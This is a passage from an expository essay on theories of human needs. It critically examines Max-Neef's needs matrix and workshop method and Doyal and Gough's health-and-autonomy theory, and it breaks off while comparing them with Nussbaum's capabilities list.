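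## Max-Neef's matrix: few needs, many ways of meeting them

In most basic needs programs, officials decided what people lacked and tried to supply it. Max-Neef wanted communities to work this out for themselves, and he designed a chart and a two-day workshop to help them. He was also less interested in how much people had than in how their way of meeting one need affected the others. For example, a man who works every night to feed his children may hardly see them, so his job meets their need for subsistence but makes their need for affection harder to meet.

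### Two postulates and nine needs

Max-Neef and his co-authors, Elizalde and Hopenhayn, start from two postulates about fundamental human needs:

1. They are finite, few and classifiable.
2. They are the same in all cultures and all historical periods.

In their view, needs seem endless only to people who confuse them with satisfiers, which multiply with every invention. This explains how needs could be few and constant, but not why we should think they are. Max-Neef concedes that there is too little evidence to be certain and appeals to common sense. He also qualifies the second postulate. He thinks seven of his nine needs go back to *Homo habilis*, roughly two million years ago, but that identity probably became a need later and freedom much later. He left transcendence off the list because he did not consider it universal yet, though he expected it to become so. Elizalde, in *Desarrollo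 a Escala Humana*, argues that needs are universal because, like our biological subsystems, they are given to us and we can't change them. But a trait we can't change may still differ from person to person, as blood type does.

These are the nine needs, with examples from *Human Scale Development*:

| Need | One way of meeting it | One thing that gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Subsistence | Food | Too little income |
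| Protection | Insurance | Violence |
| Affection | Friendship | Oppression |
| Understanding | Study | Poor schooling |
| Participation | Expressing opinions | Discrimination |
| Idleness | Daydreaming | Obsessive economic competition |
| Creation | Inventing things | Authoritarian classrooms |
| Identity | Language | Forced migration |
| Freedom | Dissent | Censorship |

Max-Neef uses "idleness" to mean time for the mind to wander, which he thinks is essential for creative people. He later called it "leisure" in *Development and human needs*.

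People meet each need in four modes. *Being* covers the qualities of a person or group, and *having* covers institutions, norms and methods rather than possessions. *Doing* covers actions. *Interacting* covers places and times, and is a makeshift translation of the Spanish verb *estar*, which is used for being somewhere or in some state. Nine needs and four modes make a matrix of 36 cells. The row for understanding looks like this:

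| Being | Having | Doing | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, astonishment, receptiveness, discipline, intuition, rationality, a critical conscience | Teachers, literature, method, policies on education and communication | Study, investigate, experiment, analyze, educate, meditate | Schools, universities, academies, groups, communities, the family |

Everything in the four cells is a satisfier. Max-Neef puts economic goods, such as books, laboratory instruments and computers, at a further level, because they make a satisfier like studying more or less effective. He thinks needs change only as fast as the species evolves, satisfiers change with history and culture, and goods change with fashion. He complains that industrial societies now produce goods for their own sake and so subordinate life to them.

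The entries are only examples. A community is supposed to begin with an empty matrix and fill in its own.

### No order above the threshold

Max-Neef denies that any need is more important in itself than the others, or that people have to meet one before they can meet the next. His exception is a "pre-systemic threshold", below which a need is so badly unmet that it takes priority over everything else. Extreme hunger is the clearest case, but he thinks a total lack of affection or the loss of identity can also drive people to self-destruction. Above the threshold, people meet several needs at once and trade some off against others.

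Max-Neef argues against a hierarchy mostly from its consequences. He expects planners who rank needs to start with subsistence and hand out food and housing, leaving people poor and dependent on outside supplies. If they treated needs as a system, he thinks, they would look for ways to meet several together. This may be good advice, but it isn't evidence against a hierarchy, since planners could run bad programs based on a correct ranking. Tay and Diener's finding that each need contributed separately to well-being supports his argument better.

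The poverty researcher Julio Boltvinik (2024), in *Contribuciones de Max Neef et al. a la teoría de las necesidades humanas*, points out that Max-Neef's threshold doesn't determine which need will dominate when somebody lacks everything. Maslow predicts that hunger will. Max-Neef could answer that the worst-met need will dominate, but then he would have to say how much loneliness is as bad as a given amount of hunger.

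Max-Neef calls every inadequately met need a poverty, because a poverty line based on income misses most of them. A person with a good salary can be poor in affection or understanding. One poverty can also lead to others. Someone unemployed for a long time runs short of money and feels unprotected. Quarrels and guilt may then damage the family's affection, the person takes less part in public life, and falling self-esteem can end in a crisis of identity. Max-Neef regards the damage as collective when millions are out of work, and sees little point in treating people one by one if they then return to a sick society.

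Using the word "poverty" this way draws attention to problems that rich countries overlook. After a group of Swedes filled in the matrix with entries such as "fear of closeness" and "avoid contact", Max-Neef wrote that one soon gets the feeling of a society of lonely people. But nearly everybody is poor in something by this standard, so the word no longer helps identify the people a government should help first.

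### Five kinds of satisfier

Max-Neef sorts satisfiers by what they do to the need they are meant for and to the other eight:

| Kind | Effect on the intended need | Effect on other needs | Examples, with the intended need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violator or destroyer | Makes it impossible to meet in the long run | Damages them | Arms race, censorship (protection) |
| Pseudo-satisfier | Creates a false sense of having met it, and may eventually prevent people from meeting it | Not part of the definition | Status symbols (identity), charity (subsistence) |
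| Inhibiting satisfier | Meets it, usually to excess | Makes them much harder to meet | Overprotective family (protection), commercial television (leisure) |
| Singular satisfier | Meets it | None | Gifts (affection), the ballot (participation) |
| Synergic satisfier | Meets it | Helps to meet them | Breastfeeding (subsistence), educational games (leisure) |

He also describes where each kind tends to come from. Violators are imposed on people, while advertisers and propagandists promote pseudo-satisfiers. Inhibiting satisfiers grow out of custom, and institutions set up singular ones. Synergic satisfiers usually come from communities themselves, though a state can encourage them. This account fits his distrust of planning from above, but a satisfier's origin doesn't determine its effects. A vaccination campaign ordered by a ministry is still preventive medicine, which he counts as synergic.

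Food aid is hard to place in this scheme. Max-Neef lists food programs as singular satisfiers of subsistence, but charity as a pseudo-satisfier of the same need. When about forty British businesspeople and activists filled in a matrix of harmful things, they put food aid under participation.

If a flood destroys a village's crops and an agency brings flour, the flour is a singular satisfier for the first few months, because it keeps people alive and does little else. If free flour keeps coming after the fields recover, farmers may find no buyers for their grain and stop planting. The villagers still eat, but they have lost their work and any say over their food, so the flour has become an inhibiting satisfier. If the agency then leaves and the villagers go hungry, the flour was arguably a pseudo-satisfier, since they were less secure than they felt. If the villagers had run the distribution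 themselves and bought grain from farmers in the next valley, the same meals could have been synergic.

So the class depends on the whole arrangement, including who controls it and how long it lasts. Max-Neef could accept this, because he says the links between satisfiers and needs vary with time, place and circumstance. His own examples put medicine in three classes. "A pill for every ill" is a pseudo-satisfier, curative medicine is singular and preventive medicine is synergic. But anyone classifying a satisfier then has to find out what it does rather than look it up in his tables, and some effects take years to appear.

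Whether something meets a need also depends on whose need it is. Max-Neef, who first published the theory while Chile was a military dictatorship, lists exile as a destroyer that supposedly provides protection. Boltvinik objects that exile can protect people and is sometimes their only option. Both can be right. Banishing critics in the name of public safety doesn't make the public safer, but a critic who escapes abroad may well be safer, although she loses her home and her friends.

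Boltvinik disputes other examples too, such as the authoritarian classroom. Max-Neef calls it an inhibiting satisfier, which implies that pupils gain understanding there. Boltvinik doubts that they gain much, and would call it a pseudo-satisfier. To settle this, somebody would have to test what the pupils have learned.

### The workshop

Max-Neef describes a workshop for fifty people:

1. The participants form five groups of ten. Each group fills in a blank matrix with whatever stops people in their society from meeting their needs, spending two hours on each of the four columns.
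2. That evening, volunteers merge the five matrices into one and remove repetitions and synonyms.
3. The next day, the participants form nine groups, one for each need. Each group takes the four cells for its need and agrees on the most damaging entry in each.
4. Everyone discusses the shorter matrix that results.
5. If there is time, the participants go through the same steps for the society they would like to live in. They do this without looking at the negative matrix, so that they don't just write down the opposites.
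6. They compare the two matrices and look for satisfiers, preferably synergic ones, that could lead from the first to the second. For each one, they ask whether the community could create it alone or would need outside help.

In early 1987, fifty senior university officials and academics did the negative part of the exercise in Bogotá. They chose twelve entries as the most important, including obedience, apathy, censorship and repressive institutions. They concluded that Colombia's underlying problem was fear, and that policies aimed only at violence might make things worse. Fear was not among the twelve, so this was their interpretation of the list, though possibly a good one. They said the exercise had shown them unexpected sides of a familiar problem.

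*Sustainable development in times of economic crisis* (Guillen-Royo, Guardiola and Garcia-Quero, 2017) describes a later use of the matrix in more detail. In May and June 2014, the researchers held three workshops in Granada, in southern Spain, when more than a third of the province's workforce was unemployed. Nearly all of the sixteen participants were out of work. Some made the negative matrix and others the ideal one, and fourteen came to a final session to look for ways to move from the negative to the ideal.

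The negative matrix was full of fear and powerlessness. Participants said that a small elite controlled local institutions, that schools taught children to compete rather than cooperate, and that people had lost touch with nature. One man said, "we need things that we do not know we need", and gave going to the countryside as an example. The ideal matrix included schools without exams, a guarantee that everyone's basic needs would be met, and more say in how the city ran its parks and farmland.

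In the last session, participants decided it was better to join existing projects than to start new ones. A member of an organic farming cooperative said the cooperative would gladly give seeds and advice to a neighborhood garden, and people could try growing vegetables on its plots before asking the council for support. Parents who wanted a different kind of school could begin by running after-school activities. Guillen-Royo and colleagues finished collecting data that June, so their study doesn't show whether anybody planted the garden.

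Guillen-Royo and colleagues stress that economic prosperity and job creation were not the main topics, even in a mostly unemployed group. The method probably explains part of this, because subsistence takes up only four of the 36 cells, and anyone who fills in the whole matrix has to spend most of the time on other needs. Participants did ask for decent jobs, especially part-time ones. To find out how much the matrix influenced what people said, the researchers would have needed a second group of unemployed people who discussed their needs without it.

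Spiering and Barrera (2021), in *Testing the quality of transformative science methods*, note that the original method has no preparation phase, monitoring or evaluation, and gives little detail on how to get from one matrix to the other. They ran 18 workshops in Chile and Germany between 2014 and 2019 with two revised versions. In Spiering's version, participants write a work plan stating who will do what by when, and are later surveyed on whether they have done it.

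### Why nine?

Max-Neef sets conditions for a good classification but never derives the number nine. People should recognize the needs as their own, and the list should be short but cover every need that people feel. It should also help them spot harmful satisfiers and design better ones. These are sensible tests of whether a list is useful, but a list of seven or twelve needs might pass them too. Max-Neef calls his list provisional and open to improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these needs are the same everywhere.

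Boltvinik compares Max-Neef's list with eight others, including those of Maslow, Doyal and Gough, and the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm. All of them include something like subsistence. Only Fromm's includes identity, and none includes freedom, although Boltvinik admits that autonomy could count as freedom if the meaning were stretched a little. Several of the others include needs that Max-Neef leaves out, such as esteem and sexual satisfaction.

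Some of these do appear in his matrix, but as satisfiers. He lists self-esteem as a way of meeting the needs for affection, identity and freedom, whereas Maslow counted esteem as a need. Max-Neef doesn't explain why self-esteem should serve affection rather than the other way round. The rows also overlap. Boltvinik finds the general need for relationships with other people split between affection and participation.

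Boltvinik also finds the columns too rigid. Friendships go under "having", as if they were possessions, and so do health systems, which no individual has. The distinction between satisfiers and goods works when the satisfier is an activity such as cooking, which a stove helps someone do. But a house protects people even when they are doing nothing, so it meets the need directly. And when "literature" is the satisfier and books are the goods, he sees little difference between the two except the name.

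### How much is enough, and who decides?

Streeten and colleagues could at least count calories, but Max-Neef says people must meet their needs "adequately" without saying how much affection or idleness is adequate. His pre-systemic threshold doesn't help, because it marks the point where one need overwhelms the rest, and a person can be well above that point and still badly off. Without a measure, nobody can say how many people in a town are poor in participation, or whether there are fewer than five years ago.

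The workshop also relies on agreement. Suppose a grandmother says that living with a large family protects everyone, while her granddaughter says it leaves her no freedom. Both views belong in the matrix, and the large family fits Max-Neef's idea of an inhibiting satisfier well. But each group has to agree on the one entry that matters most in each cell, or two in exceptional cases, and Max-Neef gives no rule for what happens if they can't. The granddaughter may just give in. *Addressing needs in the search for sustainable development* describes a version in which researchers check how far some people's satisfiers stop others from meeting their needs. This would reveal the family's conflict, but somebody would still have to decide who gives way.

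Gasper (2023), in *Understanding Max-Neef's model of human needs as a practical toolkit*, defends the model by asking what it is for. He thinks Max-Neef's own contribution was to the theory of satisfiers, especially the four modes and the attention to how one satisfier affects several needs. In the working paper *Manfred Max-Neef's Model of Human Needs Understood as a Practical Toolkit*, Gasper adds that Max-Neef intended the model for development work, not for academic philosophy or psychology. People with no connection to Max-Neef still use it to study the lives of marginalized groups and to design policies. Boltvinik partly agrees. He considers the matrix underdeveloped but thinks the five kinds of satisfier could be useful in development projects.

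Gasper's defense is a good answer to why there are nine needs. The group in Bogotá could probably have identified fear with eight or ten rows. The defense helps less with measurement and disagreement, which are practical problems. If a village can afford either a clinic or a meeting hall, the matrix can show that each would serve several needs, but the villagers will still need another way to choose.

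## Doyal and Gough: health and autonomy as the needs behind all others

Max-Neef never explained why there should be nine needs or how much of each is enough. In *A Theory of Human Need*, Doyal and Gough tried to answer both questions for their own list. They started from what anyone must be able to do in any society and derived two basic needs from that, health and autonomy. They then used research to work out what people everywhere require to meet those needs.

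### From people's aims to two basic needs

The core of the theory, which Gough (2003) restates in *Lists and thresholds*, is an argument in four steps:

1. Whatever people want to achieve, they pursue it by taking part in some form of life with others.
2. Anything that fundamentally impairs their participation therefore does them serious harm.
3. Nobody can take part in any form of life without some physical health and some autonomy.
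4. Physical health and autonomy are therefore basic needs for everyone.

A nun, a stockbroker and a fisherman may disagree about what makes life worth living, but each needs physical health and the ability to make choices. Gough calls this reasoning "neo-Kantian", after Immanuel Kant's view that people can act responsibly only if they have the physical and mental capacity to do so. Doyal and Gough deliberately assume very little about what a good life is, so that people from different cultures can accept their argument.

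Doyal and Gough count past interaction as well as present, so on their account a hermit who pursues his aims alone doesn't refute step 1. Other people taught him to speak and to grow beans, and he learned what he was capable of by dealing with them. This explains how he became someone who can act, but it doesn't show that he needs other people now.

In step 2, Doyal and Gough describe serious harm both as being unable to pursue one's own idea of the good and as impaired social participation. The two usually occur together. But a violinist who loses two fingers may have to give up the life she cared about, even though she can still work, vote and raise children. A universal need has to serve every goal, so the theory has to rely on participation and therefore leaves out some terrible losses. Doyal and Gough (1991), in *Physical Health and Autonomy*, also require the impairment to be "fundamental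 and sustained". A widow's grief would count only if it stopped her from functioning for a long time.

Step 3 concerns health rather than survival, because a crash victim in a deep coma is alive but can't do anything. Doyal and Gough also argue that ideas of health can be compared across cultures. Suppose two people have tuberculosis, and one blames bacteria while the other blames a curse. Both will find it harder to do ordinary things. Both will think something is wrong with them, unless famine or plague has made most of their neighbors ill too, and both will try to get better.

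However, people can take part in social life with very poor health. Stephen Hawking did physics for decades while almost completely paralyzed. Doyal and Gough say only that people must satisfy both needs "to some degree", so the four steps show that everyone needs a minimum of health and autonomy. Doyal and Gough go on to claim that everyone needs a high level of both, which the four steps don't show. The best additional reason for this claim is that each further loss of health usually prevents people from doing some activities.

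### Why anyone has to help

Even if everyone needs health and autonomy, it doesn't follow that anyone else must provide them. Doyal and Gough argue for that separately, starting from duties:

1. Every social group expects its members to perform certain duties.
2. A group that gives someone a duty assumes that they are able to perform it.
3. It is therefore inconsistent to give people duties while denying them what they need to perform them.
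4. In a large society, people owe this to strangers as well, so they have to support institutions that guarantee it.

Gough thinks the last step yields a plausible definition of a welfare state as one in which people are entitled to a minimum standard of well-being whatever their property or income. He thinks only a state can guarantee this, though it doesn't have to run the clinics and schools itself.

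A town that orders parents to send their children to school but has no school is inconsistent, and it could fix this either by building one or by withdrawing the order. Similarly, a government could avoid inconsistency by excusing a starving man from all his duties and letting him starve. Doyal and Gough could answer that no society excuses its poor from everything, since it still expects them to obey the law and look after their children. This gives nearly every adult some claim to help, but only as much as their duties require, so a plantation owner would owe his slaves just enough food to pick cotton.

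*A Theory of Human Need* also claims more directly that the smaller the amount of serious harm and suffering in a society, the more just it is. The plantation is unjust by this standard, without any argument about duties, but a skeptic who doubts that strangers' needs create obligations will doubt this claim too.

The argument from duties is weakest for future generations, who can't do anything for people alive today. Gough instead points out that four generations often live at the same time. People have obligations to their children and grandchildren, whose lives will go badly if everyone around them is suffering.

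Doyal and Gough also reject John Rawls's view that basic liberties take priority over other claims of justice. Gough notes that in 1993 Rawls conceded that a principle requiring society to meet basic needs might come before equal liberty, at least where people couldn't otherwise understand and use their liberties.

### Two kinds of autonomy

Autonomy of agency is the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. It has three parts:

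| Part | What it requires | Example of a serious lack |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Enough reason, confidence and responsibility to act | Severe depression |
| Understanding | Knowledge of one's culture and what it expects, usually from teachers | A child whom nobody teaches to speak |
| Opportunities | A range of socially significant activities to choose from | A woman whose family never lets her leave the house |

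Someone with even minimal autonomy can form aims and beliefs common in their society, has the confidence to act on them, and sometimes does. They recognize their actions as their own, understand what might make those actions fail, and can take responsibility for them. Doyal and Gough define mental health by what happens when one or more of these abilities is missing. They conclude that severe depression has the same core disabling symptoms in every culture, including hopelessness, indecision and lack of energy, even though cultures explain it in incompatible ways. Gough admits that their account of mental illness was not systematic.

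Setting a minimum for opportunities is harder, because even the most oppressed people make choices. A prisoner can decide whether to sleep or pace his cell. Doyal and Gough exclude such choices by counting only "significant" activities, meaning those central in all societies, such as working and raising children. But they don't specify how many of these a person must be able to choose from.

Critical autonomy adds the ability to compare different cultures' rules, question those of one's own, work with others to change them and, as a last resort, move to another culture. It requires political freedom. Doyal and Gough accept that oppressed people think critically, so they define critical autonomy by the freedoms people have rather than by how much they question. A dissident in a police state may question the rules more than most voters do, but she lacks critical autonomy because the police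 will arrest her if she tries to organize.

In self-determination theory, "autonomy" means acting willingly, as a daughter does when she happily accepts her parents' choice of husband. Her autonomy in Doyal and Gough's sense depends on what she understands and what else she could have done. Gough cites self-determination theory as powerful support for his own theory, but evidence that people everywhere want to act willingly does not show that they all need political freedom.

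### Eleven intermediate needs

Health and autonomy are too general to guide a housing department, and dwellings and diets vary too much to make a universal list. Doyal and Gough therefore looked for properties that satisfiers must have everywhere if they are to support health or autonomy. They grouped these properties into eleven intermediate needs:

| Mainly for physical health | Mainly for autonomy |
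|---|---|
| Nutritious food and clean water | Security in childhood |
| Protective housing | Significant primary relationships |
| A safe work environment | Physical security |
| A safe physical environment | Economic security |
| Safe birth control and childbearing | Appropriate education |
| Appropriate health care | |

Doyal and Gough relied on scientific studies of what makes people healthy or autonomous, and on anthropological studies of how different cultures live. With both, researchers can check whether a cause works in every culture or only in their own.

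The Mexican tortilla is an example of a local satisfier. Cooks traditionally soak the maize in water and mineral lime, which makes its niacin, a B vitamin, available to the body. Poor people in northern Italy and the American South who lived largely on untreated maize often got pellagra, a disease that damages the skin, the gut and eventually the mind. People everywhere need the calories and usable niacin that tortillas provide, so these properties belong to the intermediate need for nutritious food. Nutritious food keeps people healthy enough to work, look after their families and take part in the life around them. An Italian also needs niacin but can get it from meat instead.

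Doyal and Gough include a property in their list of needs only if it contributes to health or autonomy in every culture. They leave out sexual relationships because some people live healthy, autonomous lives without them. They don't seem to apply this test consistently. They include birth control and close relationships, though some people live healthy, autonomous lives without the first and a few do so without the second. Doyal and Gough could reasonably reply that most women will at some point be at risk from an unsafe pregnancy, and that isolation usually damages people. But the test would then be what people generally require, which weakens the case for leaving out sex.

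The division into eleven categories is also partly for convenience. Gough calls the labels "verbal wrappings" around groups of properties, and says a longer list would be more precise but harder to take in. This justifies the list better than Max-Neef justified his nine needs, because combining two of Doyal and Gough's categories would take nothing important from their theory.

### How much is enough

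Doyal and Gough want people to have the best achievable levels of health and autonomy, which they call the optimum, rather than a bare minimum or a standard that each culture sets for itself. The optimum has two versions. At the participation optimum, people can choose which activities to take part in within their culture. At the critical optimum, they can also question that culture, try to change it through politics, or leave.

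In practice, Doyal and Gough take the standard from whichever society currently meets basic needs best. In the late 1980s they chose Sweden. They also set a "constrained optimum" for countries with fewer resources, based on the best results at a similar level of development. They used Costa Rica as the standard for middle-income countries and Sri Lanka for poor ones.

Soper objected that the whole world couldn't live like Sweden, because Sweden uses too much energy. Gough replies that "ought" implies "can", so if the planet can't support Swedish standards for everyone, the constrained optimum applies. Another critic, Paul Wetherly, argued that a standard based on what countries have achieved so far brings relativism back. Gough answers that the theory is "relative in time but absolute in space", because knowledge improves over time but is the same for everyone at any given moment. That answer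 works for knowledge about vitamins, but less well for the constrained optimum, under which Sweden and a poor country are judged by different standards in the same year. Gough also concedes that a benchmark taken from the best performer is hardly the independently justified threshold that he and Doyal set out to find.

For intermediate needs, the threshold is the smallest amount that produces the optimum level of health or autonomy. Doyal and Gough call this the "minopt", short for *minimum optimorum*. They assume that each extra amount helps less than the one before, until more doesn't help. Too much can do harm, as with vitamins A and D.

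But Gough also calls the relationship "asymptotic", which strictly means that the benefit keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Suppose *x* units of health care bring people to 1 − e^(−*x*) of the best possible health. They need about 3 units to reach 95 percent, 4.6 units to reach 99 percent and 6.9 units to reach 99.9 percent. No point on this curve counts as "enough" until somebody decides how much further improvement is worth paying for. Gough acknowledges the problem for health care and, to a lesser extent, for education and economic security. The minopt works better for calories, because a well-fed person stops benefiting from more food.

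### What a society has to provide, and who decides

Nobody can meet these needs alone. Following Braybrooke, Doyal and Gough identify four things every society must do to last: produce enough satisfiers, have and raise children, pass on its culture, and maintain some political authority. They call these group tasks societal preconditions and keep them separate from needs, which belong to individuals. A cruel society could manage all four, so meeting needs optimally also requires civil and political rights, rights of access to satisfiers, and political participation.

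Gough therefore judges an economy by whether it produces enough satisfiers for everyone and whether households can turn them into health and autonomy. National income doesn't measure this, because it counts a yacht and a clinic equally if they cost the same.

Doyal and Gough argue that disputes over how best to meet needs should draw on both experts' knowledge of nutrition and disease and people's knowledge of their own lives. They took their rules for this debate from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants should have the best available technical information and the skills to discuss it, and the debate should be as democratic as possible. Experts should listen because practical knowledge can precede scientific explanation. Mexican cooks, for example, treated maize with lime, which makes its niacin easier to absorb, for centuries before scientists discovered the vitamin.

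Participants can compromise about satisfiers but not about the general character of basic needs. A village may choose between a well and a pipeline, but it can't decide by vote that girls don't need health. This protects the girls from the majority, and it also means that the theory, rather than the debate, determines what the basic needs are.

Gough accepts that he and Doyal never worked out exactly how to reconcile the two kinds of knowledge. He suggests focus groups, which can reveal what a doctor has overlooked. But if the doctor recommends a hospital birth and the women in the group want to give birth at home, someone still has to weigh the medical risk against the women's reasons.

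### Comparing countries

The theory would be of little use to governments if nobody could measure needs, so Doyal and Gough proposed indicators for physical health and for each part of autonomy. They often measured a lack of health or autonomy. For example, they used disability and the symptoms of severe depression because these have similar effects in different cultures. For intermediate needs, they looked at properties such as the calories a particular group requires each day.

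In *Why do levels of human welfare vary among nations?*, Gough and Thomas (1994) used a series of such indicators to compare countries. They criticized earlier researchers for relying on one index, usually the Physical Quality of Life Index. A single score makes countries easy to rank, but it can hide that a country does well on schooling and badly on safety.

Richer countries generally do better, but Gough and Thomas wanted to explain why the United States did relatively badly and Costa Rica relatively well. They tested seven theories with path analysis, a statistical method that estimates several causal routes at once. For instance, higher incomes might improve health directly, because people can buy better food, and indirectly, because the state can collect more tax and build clinics.

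They found that income was only one of several factors. Countries also met needs better if they were more independent economically and politically, were more democratic and respected human rights more, had more capable and willing states, and treated women more equally. Each of these was associated with better results even after accounting for the others.

Path analysis can't prove the direction of cause and effect, because researchers have to choose the possible causal paths in advance. People who are healthy and well educated may also be better at building a democracy. Still, the study is good evidence against the idea that governments can wait for growth to meet people's needs. It doesn't test whether Doyal and Gough chose the right needs, since Gough and Thomas started from the theory.

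Later research has reached similar conclusions. In *Socio-economic conditions for meeting human needs at low energy use*, Vogel and colleagues compared 106 countries on six dimensions of need satisfaction. Countries with more equal incomes, better public services and stronger democracies met needs better and required less energy to do so.

### Does precision bring cultural bias back?

In a 1993 review of Doyal and Gough, the philosopher Kate Soper raised the dilemma that relativists pose for any theory of universal need. Governments can do little with a vague list of needs, but a detailed one may reflect a single culture's idea of the good. Soper suggests that Aristotle's detailed list might have included good meat, wine, leisure and democratic institutions for male citizens, and something quite different for women and slaves.

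Soper, a sympathetic critic, thought Doyal and Gough saw this dilemma clearly. She preferred their project to relativism because relativism makes it easy to present indifference to the poor abroad as respect for other cultures.

Doyal and Gough can reply that their intermediate needs depend on facts, which researchers from any culture can check. This is convincing for clean water but less so for "appropriate" education, because the word "appropriate" doesn't settle what a child should learn. Suppose a herder wants his son to learn about animals and weather, and an official wants the boy to learn to read. If the boy only has to take part in herding life, his father may be right, but if he must also be able to question that life and leave it, the official is almost certainly right. Choosing between them depends on whether critical autonomy is a need, which facts about schooling can't settle,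 and this is where cultural bias could most easily enter.

Doyal argues that relativists who recommend tolerance rely on some universal idea of flourishing. If they think pluralism is better than dictatorship, presumably they think people flourish more under it. This is a good argument against anyone who defends pluralism because of what it does for people, but it doesn't apply to a relativist who makes no recommendations.

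The most common version of the complaint is that autonomy is a Western value, suited to people who imagine they can manage by themselves. Gough rejects this reading of autonomy. People learn what they are capable of from others, and a study he co-wrote on autonomy in Bangladesh concluded that individuals always achieve it within institutions and by depending on each other. He adds that poor and oppressed people have to act autonomously and creatively for much of their lives just to get by.

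This is a strong defense of autonomy of agency, because any society that expects adults to farm, trade or bring up children needs them to understand what they are doing and make decisions. It is a much weaker defense of critical autonomy. A religious community can expect its members to be competent and still believe that questioning its rules would ruin their lives. Gough thinks such questioning is especially necessary in the twenty-first century, but the community's elders could agree that the world is changing and conclude that their rules matter more than ever.

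### People who cannot take part

Some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never meet the conditions for minimal autonomy. A woman who can't speak or plan may enjoy music and recognize her sister, but she can't take responsibility for her actions. If participation is our most basic interest, the theory seems to have little to offer her. The argument from duties helps her even less, because nobody expects her to perform any.

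The theory can explain part of what she is owed. In a later passage that Gough quotes, Doyal and a co-author set the standard by each individual's *potential* to take part, so she needs whatever lets her do as much as she can, such as a caregiver who understands her gestures. But this doesn't explain why it would be wrong to leave her in pain if treating it wouldn't help her participate in anything. McLeod's account fits her better because he holds that a need matters because of the being who has it, whether or not that being has any goals. Doyal and Gough could accept this for her without changing their list for other people, but participation could no longer be their only basis for needs.

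### Taking part in an unjust society

Participation can also be a poor measure of how well someone's life is going. A healthy, well-trained servant may participate fully in a society that treats servants as inferior. Doyal and Gough can object that her society imposes "serious arbitrary limitations" on her, which they count as harm. But if almost everyone in that society considers the limits natural, someone has to judge them arbitrary from outside it.

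Doyal and Gough use Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* to show that needs can't simply be what a culture or individual prefers. If they were, we would find nothing wrong with a society that keeps people content with drugs, sex and ignorance. Huxley's characters are mostly healthy, and they participate in their society without difficulty and are very good at the jobs it assigns them. Doyal and Gough therefore need critical autonomy, which the characters almost entirely lack, to explain what is wrong with their lives.

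Gasper argues that this goes too far for a theory based on avoiding serious harm. Food and basic mental health are plainly necessary to avoid such harm, but the freedom to challenge one's culture needs a different and stronger defense. He would keep separate lists for minimum requirements and human flourishing. Gough calls the criticism "well taken", though he thinks the distinction between the two kinds of autonomy already largely separates these. In the 2014 version of *Lists and thresholds*, Gough adds Amartya Sen's argument that people can't properly work out their economic needs without free discussion. This makes political freedom useful for meeting needs, but it doesn't show that everyone who lacks it suffers serious harm.

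### Play, beauty and nature

Soper also called the list "somewhat puritanical and limited". It leaves out play, beauty, religion and contact with nature, except where they help people to be healthy or autonomous. A playground serves a need if it makes children more confident, but not if it is only fun. Gough treats nature in the same way, counting environmental damage when it harms people's health or autonomy.

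Doyal and Gough list what people need in order to pursue a good life, and leave each person to decide what that life consists of. They don't claim that the things they leave off the list are worthless. A healthy, autonomous woman can spend every evening playing chess, for example, but a government that chose her hobbies would be interfering.

This is a good answer as long as nobody mistakes the list for everything that matters. A city that used it to set its entire budget could close its concert hall and botanical garden without leaving anyone's needs unmet, as long as people found other ways to stay healthy and make choices. *Towards a Publicly Acceptable Postgrowth Social Policy?* (2025) instead proposes basing social policy on a "thick, eudaimonic" idea of need, which includes living well and not only the conditions for it. A thicker list would protect more of what people care about, but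 Doyal and Gough kept theirs thin so that people who disagree about the good life could accept it.

### From a floor to a ceiling

Gough has kept the two basic needs and the eleven intermediate ones in his later work, and in 2014 he applied the theory to climate change. Nobody can observe the preferences of people who aren't born yet, but those people will need food, shelter and security in childhood as much as people do now. It is much harder to predict what they will eat or how they will grow it.

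Gough's *Sufficiency as a Value Standard* (2023) calls the eleven categories "not necessarily a final list" and combines them with an upper limit on consumption. Needs set a floor below which nobody should fall. The upper limit depends on what the planet can support, and consumption above it is a luxury that not everyone could have. Between the two, people can consume more than they need without preventing others from meeting their needs.

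A ceiling on consumption requires a different argument from the floor. A second home doesn't harm its owner's health or autonomy, so the original theory gives no reason to object to it. Gough has to show that luxury consumption makes it harder for other people, including those not yet born, to meet their needs. That depends on the climate and on how much everyone else consumes, so the ceiling could change as technology improves, even if human needs stay the same.

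## Needs compared with capabilities

A woman fasting for religious reasons may eat as little as a famine victim. Both lose weight and feel too faint to work. But she could stop fasting and eat, while the famine victim has no food. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks this difference affects how well their lives are going, and since the 1980s he has argued that theories of need tend to miss it.

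In Sen's terms, a functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished or working as a programmer. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Both people in the example are undernourished, but only the woman has the capability to be well nourished. Gough similarly distinguishes celibacy from having no sex because other people prevent it.

A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings open to them. Combinations matter because one opportunity can rule out another. A nurse may be free to work nights or to put her children to bed, but she can't do both on the same night.

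Sen also stresses that people differ in how well they convert goods into functionings. Crocker (2008), in *Critique of Alternatives*, gives the example of the wrestler Milo, who needs more food than an infant but less than another wrestler of his size who has parasites. The goods people require also depend on where they live. Adam Smith observed that people in eighteenth-century England needed a linen shirt to appear in public without shame. Today a T-shirt is usually enough. This resembles the distinction between needs and satisfiers, and Doyal and Gough drew on Sen's analysis of goods to work out their intermediate needs.

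### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Sen has never committed himself to one list of the capabilities that matter most. Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, explains that he wants the people affected by a policy to choose them through public discussion. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks an approach to social justice needs a definite list. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she named ten capabilities that every government should guarantee to its citizens, up to some threshold. Gough compared them with his and Doyal's needs in 2003, and again in 2014. This table follows his matches:

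| Nussbaum's capability | What it includes | Closest match in Doyal and Gough |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Living to a normal age | Survival |
| Bodily health | Good health, food, shelter | Physical health; food and water; housing; safe birth control and childbearing |
| Bodily integrity | Moving about freely, safety from assault, sexual satisfaction, choice about reproduction | Physical security; security in childhood |
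| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, artistic and religious expression, pleasure | Understanding; education |
| Emotions | Loving, grieving, feeling justified anger | Close relationships; security in childhood |
| Practical reason | Forming an idea of the good and planning one's life | Critical autonomy |
| Affiliation | Friendship, compassion, self-respect, freedom from discrimination | Social participation (a partial match) |
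| Other species | Living with concern for animals, plants and nature | **None** |
| Play | Laughter and recreation | **None** |
| Control over one's environment | Taking part in politics, owning property, seeking work on equal terms | Critical participation; economic security |
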